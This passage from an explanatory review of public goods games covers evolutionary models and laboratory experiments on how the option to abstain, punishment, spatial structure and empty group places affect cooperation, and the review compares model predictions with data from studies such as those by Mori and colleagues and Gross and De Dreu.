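Here g₁ is the chance that the number of newcomers falls from one divided by the chance that it rises from one, g₂ is the same ratio starting from two newcomers, and so on. If all strategies earn the same, every ratio is 1 and the newcomer succeeds with probability 1/M.

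In one common copying rule, a person compares himself with someone else and switches to that person's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w × gain)), where gain is how much more the other person earns and w measures how much payoffs matter. People therefore sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. With w = 1 and a population of 100, a single newcomer's strategy spreads to everyone 9.5% of the time if it always earns 0.1 more than the others, and about once in 210,000 times if it always earns 0.1 less.

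Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, applied this approach to the linear game with groups of five, a multiplier of 3, an outside payoff of 1 and 100 people:

| Strategy everyone uses | Who can take over | Chance per newcomer | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Free-riders | 8% | 39% |
| Free-ride | Abstainers | 25% | 13% |
| Abstain | Cooperators | 7% | 48% |

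The population still cycles, but it spends the most time in the states that are hardest to leave. The long-run average payoff is 1.26, higher than the 1 that the equations predict. The payoff is 2 under full cooperation, 1 for abstaining and 0 under universal free-riding.

*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) still uses this method, applying it to a pool whose multiplier changes with the mix of strategies. But the method suits the well game badly. With a threshold of 4, cooperators and free-riders settle into a mix that takes very long to break up by chance in a large population. The next experiment would come long before then, so a calculation that considers only pure states would miss the mix where the population spends its time. A direct simulation is safer in this case.

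### When the group is almost the whole population

Suppose a hamlet has five households, and four of them pay for a well that needs four contributions. This is an equilibrium, but if one of the four copies the free-rider, who earns more, nobody has a well. In a large population this rarely happens, because a free-rider's average payoff comes from many groups that don't depend on the person copying him.

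Pacheco and colleagues studied this effect in groups of ten with a threshold of five and a return that rises with each further contributor. With a multiplier of 12, the equations for an infinite population predict a tipping point above which everyone ends up cooperating. In a population of ten, cooperators do worse than free-riders whatever their number, so selection favours free-riders. In a population of 20, cooperators do better only when they make up about half of it. By a population of 40, the pattern resembles that of an infinite population. With a multiplier of 8, the tipping point and the stable mix of cooperators and free-riders exist only above a critical population size.

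Pacheco and colleagues attribute the reversal to what biologists call spite. Refusing to contribute also harms the others in the group, and in a small population a player's success is measured against those same people.

The well game with a threshold of 4 and no barrel behaves similarly. If groups of five form at random within a small population, cooperators earn more than free-riders only in these ranges:

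| Population | Number of cooperators at which paying earns more |
|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | none |
| 12 | 9 |
| 20 | 13 to 16 |
| 50 | 31 to 42 |
| 100 | 60 to 86 |
| Unlimited | 58.6% to 87.6% of the population |

The equations are therefore a fair guide for 100 people and a poor one for 20. But the reversal happens because people copy one another. If the five people in the hamlet instead chose their best reply to what the others were doing, they would work out that the well depends on them and keep paying.

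Small populations make cooperation harder in the linear game too. With groups of ten drawn from a population of 55, the multiplier has to exceed 12 before cooperators do better than free-riders, compared with 10 in a very large population.

### Adding people who punish

Fining free-riders costs money, so, as with disapproval that takes effort, people do better to leave it to others. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues asked how punishment could get started. They added a fourth type to the linear game, the punisher, who contributes and then imposes a fine of 1 on each free-rider in the group, at a cost of 0.3 per fine.

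| Share of time in each state | Punishers | Cooperators | Free-riders | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must take part | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| People may abstain | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

If everyone must take part, a lone punisher among free-riders contributes, pays for four fines and fails to spread. When people may abstain, abstainers replace the free-riders, and a punisher who enters a population of abstainers has hardly anyone to fine. The punisher then has a 7% chance of taking over, the same as an ordinary cooperator. Cooperators soon lose to free-riders, whereas punishers are replaced only by non-punishing cooperators, each of whom has a 1% chance of taking over by luck. Average earnings rise to about 1.8.

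Punishing more types of player did not help. Fining cooperators who failed to punish made almost no difference, because punishers, cooperators and free-riders are rarely present together. Fining abstainers as well cut the punishers' share of time from 72% to 40%, because a lone punisher among abstainers then has many people to fine and takes over in only 0.5% of cases.

These results assume that abstainers do not affect the pool. Song and colleagues let each abstainer add up to 1 to the pool or take up to 1 from it. When abstaining gives a payoff of 1, punishers prevail at multipliers above about 2 if abstainers have no effect, above about 1.4 if each adds 1, and above 3 if each takes 1. At a multiplier of 3, harmful abstainers dominate the population 85% of the time.

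The mechanism can also fail when abstainers help the group. If the payoff for abstaining is only 0.5 and each abstainer adds 1 to the pool, free-riders take over completely. Two free-riders in a group with three such abstainers get 1.5 each, so they have no reason to abstain. When abstainers add this much, punishers can dominate only if the payoff for abstaining is more than about 0.6.

Song and colleagues found that, across 10,000 random choices of the parameters, punishers almost never did well when abstaining had a negative payoff. But they also found that when abstainers took 1 each from the pool and the multiplier was 3, punishers survived until the payoff from abstaining fell to about −0.9. Abstainers harm free-riders too, so abstaining can still be the better choice for free-riders.

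An institution can take over the fining. According to *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, optional participation lets an institution secure full cooperation at a much lower cost, whatever the initial number of cooperators, and penalties cost considerably less than rewards. A group can also refuse entry. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) simulates people who judge one another by reputation. Cooperation did not last when anyone could join, but it did when every member had to approve a newcomer.

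### People who sometimes do not turn up

Many people join only some of the time. In *Evolution of cooperation in public goods games with probabilistic participation*, Sasaki, Okada and Unemi (2008) gave each person in the linear game a probability of joining and a level of contribution between 0 and 1, and let both evolve in small steps. With the usual numbers (groups of five, multiplier 3, outside payoff 1), the balance point corresponds to the familiar one, but now everyone joins 54% of the time and contributes half of the maximum.

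Near that point the population moves in closed loops, but if very few players join at the start, eventually nobody does. Contribution levels then have no effect on anyone's payoff, so they drift at random. If they drift above one half, joining again gives a higher payoff than staying out. In later simulations, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2015) found that the population can split into many strategies before this variety collapses (*Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games*).

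People may also miss the game for reasons they don't control, such as illness or a flooded road. Ginsberg and Fu (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, assume that each invited person is absent with a fixed probability α and gets the outside payoff instead. With N people invited, N(1 − α) turn up on average. Since a contributor gets back r/S in a group of S, one would expect cooperation to win whenever r exceeds N(1 − α). This is roughly right for large groups in much larger populations, but for small groups the multiplier has to be higher. With five people invited:

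| Chance of absence α | N(1 − α) | Multiplier needed, very large population | Multiplier needed, population of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.02 | 6.05 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.88 | 3.65 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 2.25 | 2.61 |

The shortcut fails because groups never shrink below a pair, so the multiplier must exceed 2 here too, however many people stay away.

With a multiplier of 3, cooperators take over once 46.1% are absent, the same share that abstains at the balance point of the voluntary game. But the absentees here do not return when the game becomes attractive, so groups stay small and cooperators replace the free-riders permanently instead of cycling with them.

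More absence always helps cooperators in the linear game, but in the well game too much of it makes cooperation impossible. Suppose that each household misses the well project 20% of the time, nobody fills its place, and four payments are needed. If everyone present pays, their payoffs are the same as in a full group drawn from a population of 80% cooperators, where paying earns more than free-riding. Universal cooperation is therefore stable, which it isn't when everyone turns up. However, the tipping point rises from 59% to 73%, because some of the cooperators are absent. If half the households are absent, a payment is decisive at most 25% of the time, which is too rarely to sustain cooperation.

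Ginsberg and Fu also let the probability of absence evolve, in groups of two. When the multiplier is below about 2, contributions shrink until people stop taking part, but cooperation returns briefly when chance restores enough willing contributors.

### Neighbours

When people play only with their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and mostly meet one another. In *Phase Transitions and Volunteering in Spatial Public Goods Games*, Szabó and Hauert (2002) placed the players of the linear game on a square grid. Each player played with the four nearest neighbours and sometimes copied one of them, occasionally by mistake. The outside payoff was 1.

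If everyone had to take part, cooperators survived only when the multiplier was above 4.53. With abstainers, all three strategies persisted at any multiplier from 2 to 4.60. Free-riders invaded clusters of cooperators, abstainers invaded the free-riders, and cooperators moved into the space held by abstainers, creating waves that travelled across the grid. Above 4.60 the abstainers disappeared, because cooperators and free-riders together did better than abstainers did on their own. Below 2, only abstainers remained.

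The limits depend heavily on the details of the model. On a grid with eight neighbours, where people copied only those doing better, Hauert found that abstainers disappeared above 3.01 and free-riders above 3.68. The last free-riders typically took 20,000 to 30,000 generations to die out, so the mix would look stable in a shorter run. With a noisier copying rule, cooperators would have gone extinct without abstainers even at 3.8.

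Near a multiplier of 2, free-riders are so rare that they can die out by chance on a small grid, leaving only cooperators. Szabó and Hauert therefore used grids of 160,000 to 4 million players.

Playing only with neighbours helps cooperators less as each person has more neighbours. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial evolutionary public goods game on complete graph and dense complex networks*, found that when everyone is connected to everyone else in a finite population, the linear game ends with only abstainers at low multipliers and only free-riders at high ones. Cooperators dominated as the number of neighbours fell. A grid may not help cooperation when participation is left to chance. Chen and Szolnoki (2016), in *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that when people merely joined with some probability, a grid supported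 cooperation no better than a well-mixed population.

With a threshold, clusters of payers have to be the right shape. Suppose that each household in the well game has a project with its four nearest neighbours, and every non-payer has a barrel. With a threshold of 2, two payers side by side get 20 each. Any household next to one of them can also get a well by paying, so the project spreads. With a threshold of 3, four payers in a square block can keep their wells, but each household next to the block has only one paying neighbour, so it does better with the barrel.

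With a threshold of 4, any patch of payers surrounded by abstainers eventually breaks up, however large it is. Every such patch has a corner household with at most two paying neighbours, so its project gets at most three payments and fails. That household does better to leave, which creates a new corner. Interaction between neighbours can therefore start a low-threshold project from almost nothing, but starting a high-threshold project remains difficult.

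### Different learning speeds

The closed loops of the linear game also depend on everyone learning equally fast. *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates* (Masuda, 2008) analyses rock-paper-scissors, which has the same kind of cycle. Its population contains fast and slow learners, who play against and copy members of both groups.

Any difference in speed makes the population settle at the balance point if equal speeds would produce closed loops. If equal speeds would produce ever wider swings, the difference must be large enough to overcome them. The proof requires that people occasionally copy someone who is doing no better. For the linear game with abstainers, the evidence comes from simulations.

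Quick learners don't necessarily earn more than slow ones when strategies cycle, because the strategy that looks successful now may soon be the wrong one. They do have an advantage when one strategy is always best, since they find it first and exploit slower learners for a while.

People may also learn from their own results instead of copying others. In *Defensive withdrawal or benefit radiation*, a 2025 study of adaptive participation, people become more likely to repeat a choice to join or abstain when it earns them more than they aspire to, and less likely when it earns them less. Cooperation is highest when the payoff they aspire to equals the most a cooperator could earn. When aspirations are lower, cooperators protect themselves by withdrawing from groups that exploit them. When aspirations are higher, clusters of cooperators expand because their members benefit one another.

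## Testing the models on people

To measure the effect of the option to abstain, experimenters have to compare games with and without it. The models assume that people act on what they expect others to do, so experimenters should also ask participants for those expectations and pay them for accurate answers. Testing predictions about cycles and tipping points takes many rounds, with feedback after each.

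Most experiments test only part of the models. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, had people play 57 rounds of the linear game, but always let them abstain. Mori and colleagues had people play the threshold game with and without the option to abstain and asked for their expectations, but each game lasted one round.

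### Cycles in the linear game

Semmann and colleagues divided 280 biology students into 20 groups of 14. In each round, a computer picked six members of a group. Each of the six either took €1.25 for certain or joined the game. Those who joined paid either €1.25 or nothing into a pool, without knowing how many others had joined. The computer multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among those who had joined. A player therefore got back 60 cents of each euro they paid in if all six joined, and €1.20 if only three did.

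For the first seven rounds, participants saw false results, which showed mostly abstainers to some groups, mostly cooperators to others and mostly free-riders to the rest. In theory, cooperators should do best after a run of abstainers, free-riders after cooperators, and abstainers after free-riders. In round 8, the predicted role was the most common in all three cases.

The game then continued for 50 rounds with true results. When the most common role in a group changed from one round to the next, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the other. The long-run averages were also close to the theory, which gives the following values for groups of six and a multiplier of 3.6:

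| | Theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who abstained | 42% | 33% |
| Cooperation rate among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Cooperator's average payoff | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Free-rider's average payoff | €1.25 | €1.46 |

In theory, all three roles should earn the same. Cooperators' earnings did not differ significantly from an abstainer's €1.25. Free-riders earned significantly more, probably because they were rarer than at the equilibrium.

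It is less clear whether the cycles would have lasted. From round 21 on, the average shares across all groups hardly changed, which could mean that each group had settled down or that the groups were cycling out of step. To make the cycles visible, the researchers aligned the groups at the round when a given role first peaked. A share that has just peaked will usually fall by chance alone, so the better evidence for cycles is that the predicted role rose next.

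The experiment also had no groups in which participation was compulsory. The conclusion that abstention sustained cooperation therefore rests on a comparison with other experiments, in which contributions to a compulsory linear game usually fall almost to zero.

### How expectations sort people

Suppose the threshold in the well game is 4 and three people expect 50%, 80% and 95% of the other participants to pay:

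| Expected cooperation | Cooperator's average | Free-rider's average | Choice if everyone must join | Choice with a barrel worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.6 | 1.9 | free-ride | abstain |
| 80% | 14.6 | 12.3 | cooperate | cooperate |
| 95% | 19.6 | 24.4 | free-ride | free-ride |

Without the option to abstain, one participant in three contributes. With it, the pessimist leaves and one in two of those remaining contributes, although nobody has become more generous or changed their mind about the others. Mori and colleagues predicted that this sorting would raise the cooperation rate. They also expected some people to anticipate it, become more hopeful about those who remained, and decide to contribute.

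The researchers tested the models in February 2022 on 191 students at two universities in Tokyo, who took part online in sessions of about 30. Each student played six games, one for each combination of a threshold (2, 4 or 5) and a rule on participation (compulsory or voluntary). Half played the voluntary games first. Before each choice, they estimated how many of 30 other people would cooperate, free-ride or abstain. They did not find out what anyone else had chosen until the end, so they could not learn from one game to the next. Their bonus depended on either the accuracy of their estimates or the points they earned, in one game picked at random.

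### What they chose

The reported success rates and average payoffs determine how many students chose each role:

| Threshold and rule | Cooperators | Free-riders | Abstainers | Cooperation rate among participants | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, compulsory | 100 | 91 | – | 52% | 84% |
| 2, voluntary | 82 | 38 | 71 | 68% | 96% |
| 4, compulsory | 135 | 56 | – | 71% | 54% |
| 4, voluntary | 91 | 7 | 93 | 93% | 96% |
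| 5, compulsory | 150 | 41 | – | 79% | 30% |
| 5, voluntary | 133 | 0 | 58 | 100% | 100% |

The option to abstain raised the cooperation rate by 16, 22 and 21 percentage points. These effects are large, and the 95% confidence interval for the smallest is 6 to 25 points. With a threshold of 5, nobody who joined kept their money, as the theory predicts. The success rates are calculated probabilities that a random group of five participants would include enough cooperators, not observed frequencies.

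The effect on earnings is more mixed. The next table leaves out the 10 points that everyone started with, so that an abstainer gets 10:

| Threshold | Average payoff, compulsory | Participants only, voluntary | Everyone, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 19.4 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 20.0 | 17.0 |

With a threshold of 4 or 5, people in the compulsory game earned less on average than the 10 points they would have received for abstaining, so an option to abstain had a lot of room to raise earnings. With a threshold of 2, most compulsory groups already succeeded. The option to abstain still helped groups a little, but 71 people took the 10 points when the average in the compulsory game was 20, and the population as a whole earned less.

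### Pessimists who left and people who became more hopeful

Both predicted mechanisms operated. Students who had expected little cooperation in the compulsory game were more likely to leave when they could. Students who had free-ridden in it were also more likely to leave, with odds about three times those of students who had paid.

To measure the second mechanism, Mori and colleagues looked only at the students who joined the voluntary game and compared their choices there with their own choices in the compulsory one. Any rise in cooperation within this group comes from people changing what they did, and the rest of the total rise comes from who left:

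| Threshold | Total rise in cooperation rate | Due to people leaving | Due to people changing their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 points | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 22 points | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 21 points | 7 | 14 |

The 8 points in the last column for a threshold of 2 could be due to chance, but the figures for thresholds of 4 and 5 could not. Most people who switched from free-riding to paying had also raised their estimate of how many others would pay.

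The number of people who left is further evidence that expectations changed. Joining is worthwhile for someone who expects more than 24% of participants to pay when the threshold is 2, more than 71% when it is 4, and more than 90% when it is 5. If the option to leave had not changed anyone's expectations, the most people should have left when the threshold was 5, but the fewest did. Many students seem to have worked out that nobody would join that game in order to free-ride.

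The 71 people who left when the threshold was 2 are harder to explain, since anyone who joined and paid needed only one other payer to succeed. Some may have preferred a guaranteed 10 points to a gamble, even a good one.

### Compared with the equilibrium

The stable equilibria have cooperation rates of 41.4%, 87.6% and 100% for thresholds of 2, 4 and 5, whether or not players can abstain. In the voluntary games, the observed rates were 68%, 93% and 100%, each at least as high as predicted. With a threshold of 2, most participants cooperated even though cooperators averaged 19.7 and free-riders 27.1.

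The larger departure from equilibrium was in abstention, since nobody abstains at these equilibria but 37%, 49% and 30% of the students did. Given how the participants behaved, joining and paying would have brought each of them between 19 and 20 points instead of 10. They were too pessimistic, and without feedback they could not find this out.

People also didn't weigh their own influence as the theory assumes. Suppose the threshold is 2 and one person expects 30% of the others to pay, while another expects 95%. The first has a 41% chance of making the decisive payment and in theory should pay, while the second has almost no chance and should free-ride. In the experiment, the people who paid were those who expected others to pay, so expected cooperation predicted choices better than the pivotal probability did.

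People may be willing to pay because they think others will, but the causation may also run partly the other way, with people who intend to pay assuming that others are like them. Paying participants for accurate estimates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The sorting result is less exposed to it because it links an estimate made in one game to a decision to leave another.

### A game in which beliefs did not sort people

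The false consensus effect is the tendency to assume that others are like oneself. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, tested whether it makes cooperators more willing to join. They used a linear game for two people, played once. Each player had 20 tokens, and each token was worth 3 points to its owner if kept, or 2 points to each player if put into a joint account. Each player would earn 60 points if both kept all their tokens and 80 if both contributed them all.

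Participants first played a prisoner's dilemma, which showed who was willing to cooperate, and guessed how many others would cooperate. Cooperators expected 48% of the others to cooperate, and free-riders expected 31%. If the sorting argument is right, this difference should have made cooperators keener to enter the game with the joint account.

Making participation voluntary did not raise contributions. When people could take 61 points instead of playing, 86% still played, and they contributed an average of 22% of their tokens, the same as in a compulsory version. When the outside payoff was raised to 70 points, half of them opted out, and those who remained again contributed about 22%. Of the traits measured, including cooperativeness and optimism, only a taste for risk had a significant effect on who entered.

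The difference between the games may explain much of the conflict with Mori and colleagues. In a linear game, a selfish person keeps his tokens whatever he expects of his partner, but he gains more by joining if he expects more from his partner, so optimism attracts free-riders as well as cooperators. With a threshold of 4 or 5, most free-riding in the compulsory game comes from people who think the project will fail, and a barrel attracts these people.

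Orbell and Dawes found that an exit helped in a linear two-person game, so the type of game cannot fully explain when an exit helps. They gave the exit to only some people, which makes it harder to tell whether cooperators stayed or free-riders changed their minds. The students in Tokyo, by contrast, played both with and without the exit.

Nosenzo and Tufano also tested a version in which players could exit after contributing. Both players contributed and saw what the other had given, and either could then cancel the deal, which left each with 61 points. Contributions rose to 47% of the tokens. People who had given more than their partner cancelled 80% of the time, and this threat seems to have made potential free-riders give more. But at least one player cancelled in 76% of the pairs, so most of the higher contributions never produced anything.

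Nosenzo and Tufano review earlier experiments by Hauk (2003) and by My and Chalvignac (2010), which also found that an option to stay out increased cooperation, though only weakly in My and Chalvignac's case. Because people in those experiments played repeatedly, they could stay out in response to earlier rounds, so the results mix the effect of choosing whether to enter with the effect of threatening to leave.

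### When a private solution weakens the group

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, reached the opposite conclusion about thresholds. They gave groups of four a shared problem, which they illustrate with a village facing a flood. In that example, each member received 10 points in each of ten rounds and could keep them or put them towards a shared dam, which needed 160 points, or a private dam. Anyone with neither dam at the end lost all the points they had kept. Members saw one another's choices after every round.

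If all four shared the cost of the dam equally, each paid 40 of their 100 points and kept 60. A private dam cost between 40 and 80 points, depending on the version. Each person who built alone left the others with a larger share to pay. Three people could still build the shared dam and keep 47 points each, but two would keep only 20 each. When a private dam cost 50 points, its owner kept 50, so one departure was enough to make everyone else better off leaving too. When it cost 60 or 70, two people had to leave before the others were better off doing the same.

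When a private dam cost 80 points, 80% of people ended up protected by a shared one, but when it cost 40, 99% built their own. On average, groups switched to the shared dam only when a private one cost more than about 1.7 times a fair share, or 68 points. People therefore kept as little as 32 points when a shared dam would have let them keep 60. Groups wasted 45 points on average compared with a perfectly coordinated shared dam, and they wasted the most at intermediate prices, where some members paid for the shared dam while others built their own.

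In a separate task, Gross and De Dreu measured how much each person would give up to help a stranger. Those who would give up more also paid more towards the shared dam, but the measure was unrelated to spending on private dams. Free-riders were no more likely than cooperators to switch to a private dam when it became cheaper. The people who built their own dams were therefore not simply selfish, and the results support the models' treatment of abstaining as a third strategy, separate from free-riding.

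In a second experiment, members could also fine one another, paying 1 point for every 3 they took away. Fines made shared dams more common but lowered total earnings. The people who gave most to the shared dam fined those who were building their own, and those people fined them back. Both groups mostly left the free-riders alone. In Hauert and colleagues' model of punishment, too, punishers did much worse when they fined abstainers as well as free-riders.

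Every version of these games included a private dam, so they can't show what happens without one. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison with 50 groups of four. Without a private solution, 78% of groups solved the problem together, and this share fell as the private solution became cheaper. At the lowest price, none of the groups whose members had equal resources produced the shared solution.

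That last figure overstates the harm. The private option's lowest price was 45 points, equal to one person's share of the cost of the shared solution, so members who gave up on the group lost nothing. The harm is clearest at the middle prices. Where resources were unequal, the private option also hurt poorer members, because the shared solution depended on help from richer members who no longer needed it.

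### Whether someone fills the empty place

Mori and colleagues argue that both results are right, for different kinds of group. In their data, the exit option raised the share of participants who paid but lowered the number who paid at every threshold, from 100 to 82, from 135 to 91 and from 150 to 133. Whether groups succeed depends on the share if new members replace those who leave, and on the number if the places stay empty, as they did in the experiments with private dams.

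This is the difference that the absentee weight ρ measures. Applying the formula to the choices in the table gives the success rates that the same 191 people would have had in groups of each kind:

| Threshold | Compulsory | Voluntary, ρ = 0 | Voluntary, ρ = 0.5 | Voluntary, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 84% | 71% |
| 4 | 54% | 96% | 39% | 16% |
| 5 | 30% | 100% | 37% | 16% |

The exit stops helping when ρ, the share of abstainers who leave an empty place behind, reaches about 0.52 for a threshold of 2, 0.33 for a threshold of 4 and 0.63 for a threshold of 5. With a threshold of 4, it does harm if more than a third of the abstainers' places stay empty, because so many people left that game.

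The calculation assumes that people would make the same choices in all three cases, but they probably wouldn't, because a person who knows that empty places will stay empty has less reason to join. Mori and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in January 2024, with 182 students at Osaka University and a threshold of 4. Each student played with ρ at 0, 0.5 and 1, so the computer put none, half or all of the abstainers into groups as non-paying members.

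With ρ at 0, 29% of students abstained and 88% of groups would have succeeded, close to the 96% in Tokyo. With ρ at 0.5, 66% abstained. Even if all the rest had paid, the effective cooperation rate would have been 51% and only a fifth of the groups would have succeeded. Someone who joined and paid would have averaged about 0 at best, so the abstainers were right to take the 10 points. Even more students abstained with ρ at 1.

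The change in ρ had a larger effect than the calculation from the first experiment suggested, because people expected it and stayed away. Students were also more hopeful about the others when ρ was lower. To benefit from voluntary membership, a group therefore has to be able to replace the people who decline, and potential members have to know that it can.

The second experiment shows that changing ρ alone is enough to turn a project that nearly always succeeds into one that usually fails. It had no compulsory game, so it doesn't directly show that an exit does harm when places stay empty. The success rate of at most 20% at a ρ of 0.5 is far below the 54% in the compulsory game in Tokyo, but the students were different. The experiment also doesn't show that ρ accounts for everything Gross and De Dreu found, because their subjects could give any amount, saw what others gave, and had ten rounds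 to adjust.

### What a single round leaves open

The theory suggests that some of the advantage of allowing abstention would disappear if people kept playing. In the compulsory games, the cooperation rates of 71% and 79% for thresholds of 4 and 5 were above the tipping points of 59% and 76%. If people copied whoever was doing better, cooperation should climb to 88% and 100%, even without the option to abstain. In the voluntary games, participants earned about twice as much as abstainers, so the abstainers should come back, and both versions would end in the same equilibrium.

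The option to abstain would still matter where the starting point is worse. With a threshold of 5, the compulsory game began only about three points above its tipping point, and cooperation would have collapsed in a slightly more pessimistic group. When people could abstain, everyone who joined contributed from the beginning. Mori and colleagues leave to future work whether voluntary participation helps people maintain cooperation as well as start it.

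Spiller and Bolle's threshold experiment did not let people opt out. When all members had the same ratio of cost to benefit, contributions rose slightly over eight rounds, whereas in linear games they usually fall. People whose payment had been decisive in one round were more likely to pay in the next, even though the groups had changed. So the pivotal probability, which explained little of what the students in Tokyo did, may matter more once people have seen a single payment decide the outcome.

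Spiller and Bolle also concluded that no theory in which all players are identical could describe their data. In the experiments by Mori and colleagues, players had the same benefit, cost and barrel, and differed only in expectations and tastes. If costs had differed too, they would have influenced who joined, as beliefs did. That could strengthen the effect if the people who would have found it hardest to pay left, or weaken it if hopeful people with high costs joined to free-ride.

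Another limitation is that each student played the game both with and without the exit, one soon after the other. This lets researchers follow individuals, but it also draws attention to the exit, and some students may have changed their estimates because they took the rule change as a hint that they should. People who had only ever known one version might react less.

Later experiments have moved towards repeated games. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025) reports an online threshold game with 1,401 people, who could cooperate in a small local group or at a higher, global level. The option to cooperate locally reduced global cooperation, and a larger reward for global success restored it. The local project drew contributors away from the larger group much as private dams did, although, unlike a barrel, it also depended on other people. People's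 identification with a group affected how much they cooperated, and cooperating changed how strongly they identified with it. Having an alternative to the larger group may therefore change more than people's expectations about others.

*Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026) describes a repeated game in which people can buy information and opt out. Three contributors share a project with a fourth player in a different role. From the second round on, each contributor can choose to stay out for 25 points. Before deciding, contributors who suspect free-riding can pay 3 points to see what the others did in the previous round. If one contributor stays out, the others carry on and divide the proceeds among fewer people. If two or more stay out, the project doesn't go ahead, so no contributor can be left to carry it alone.
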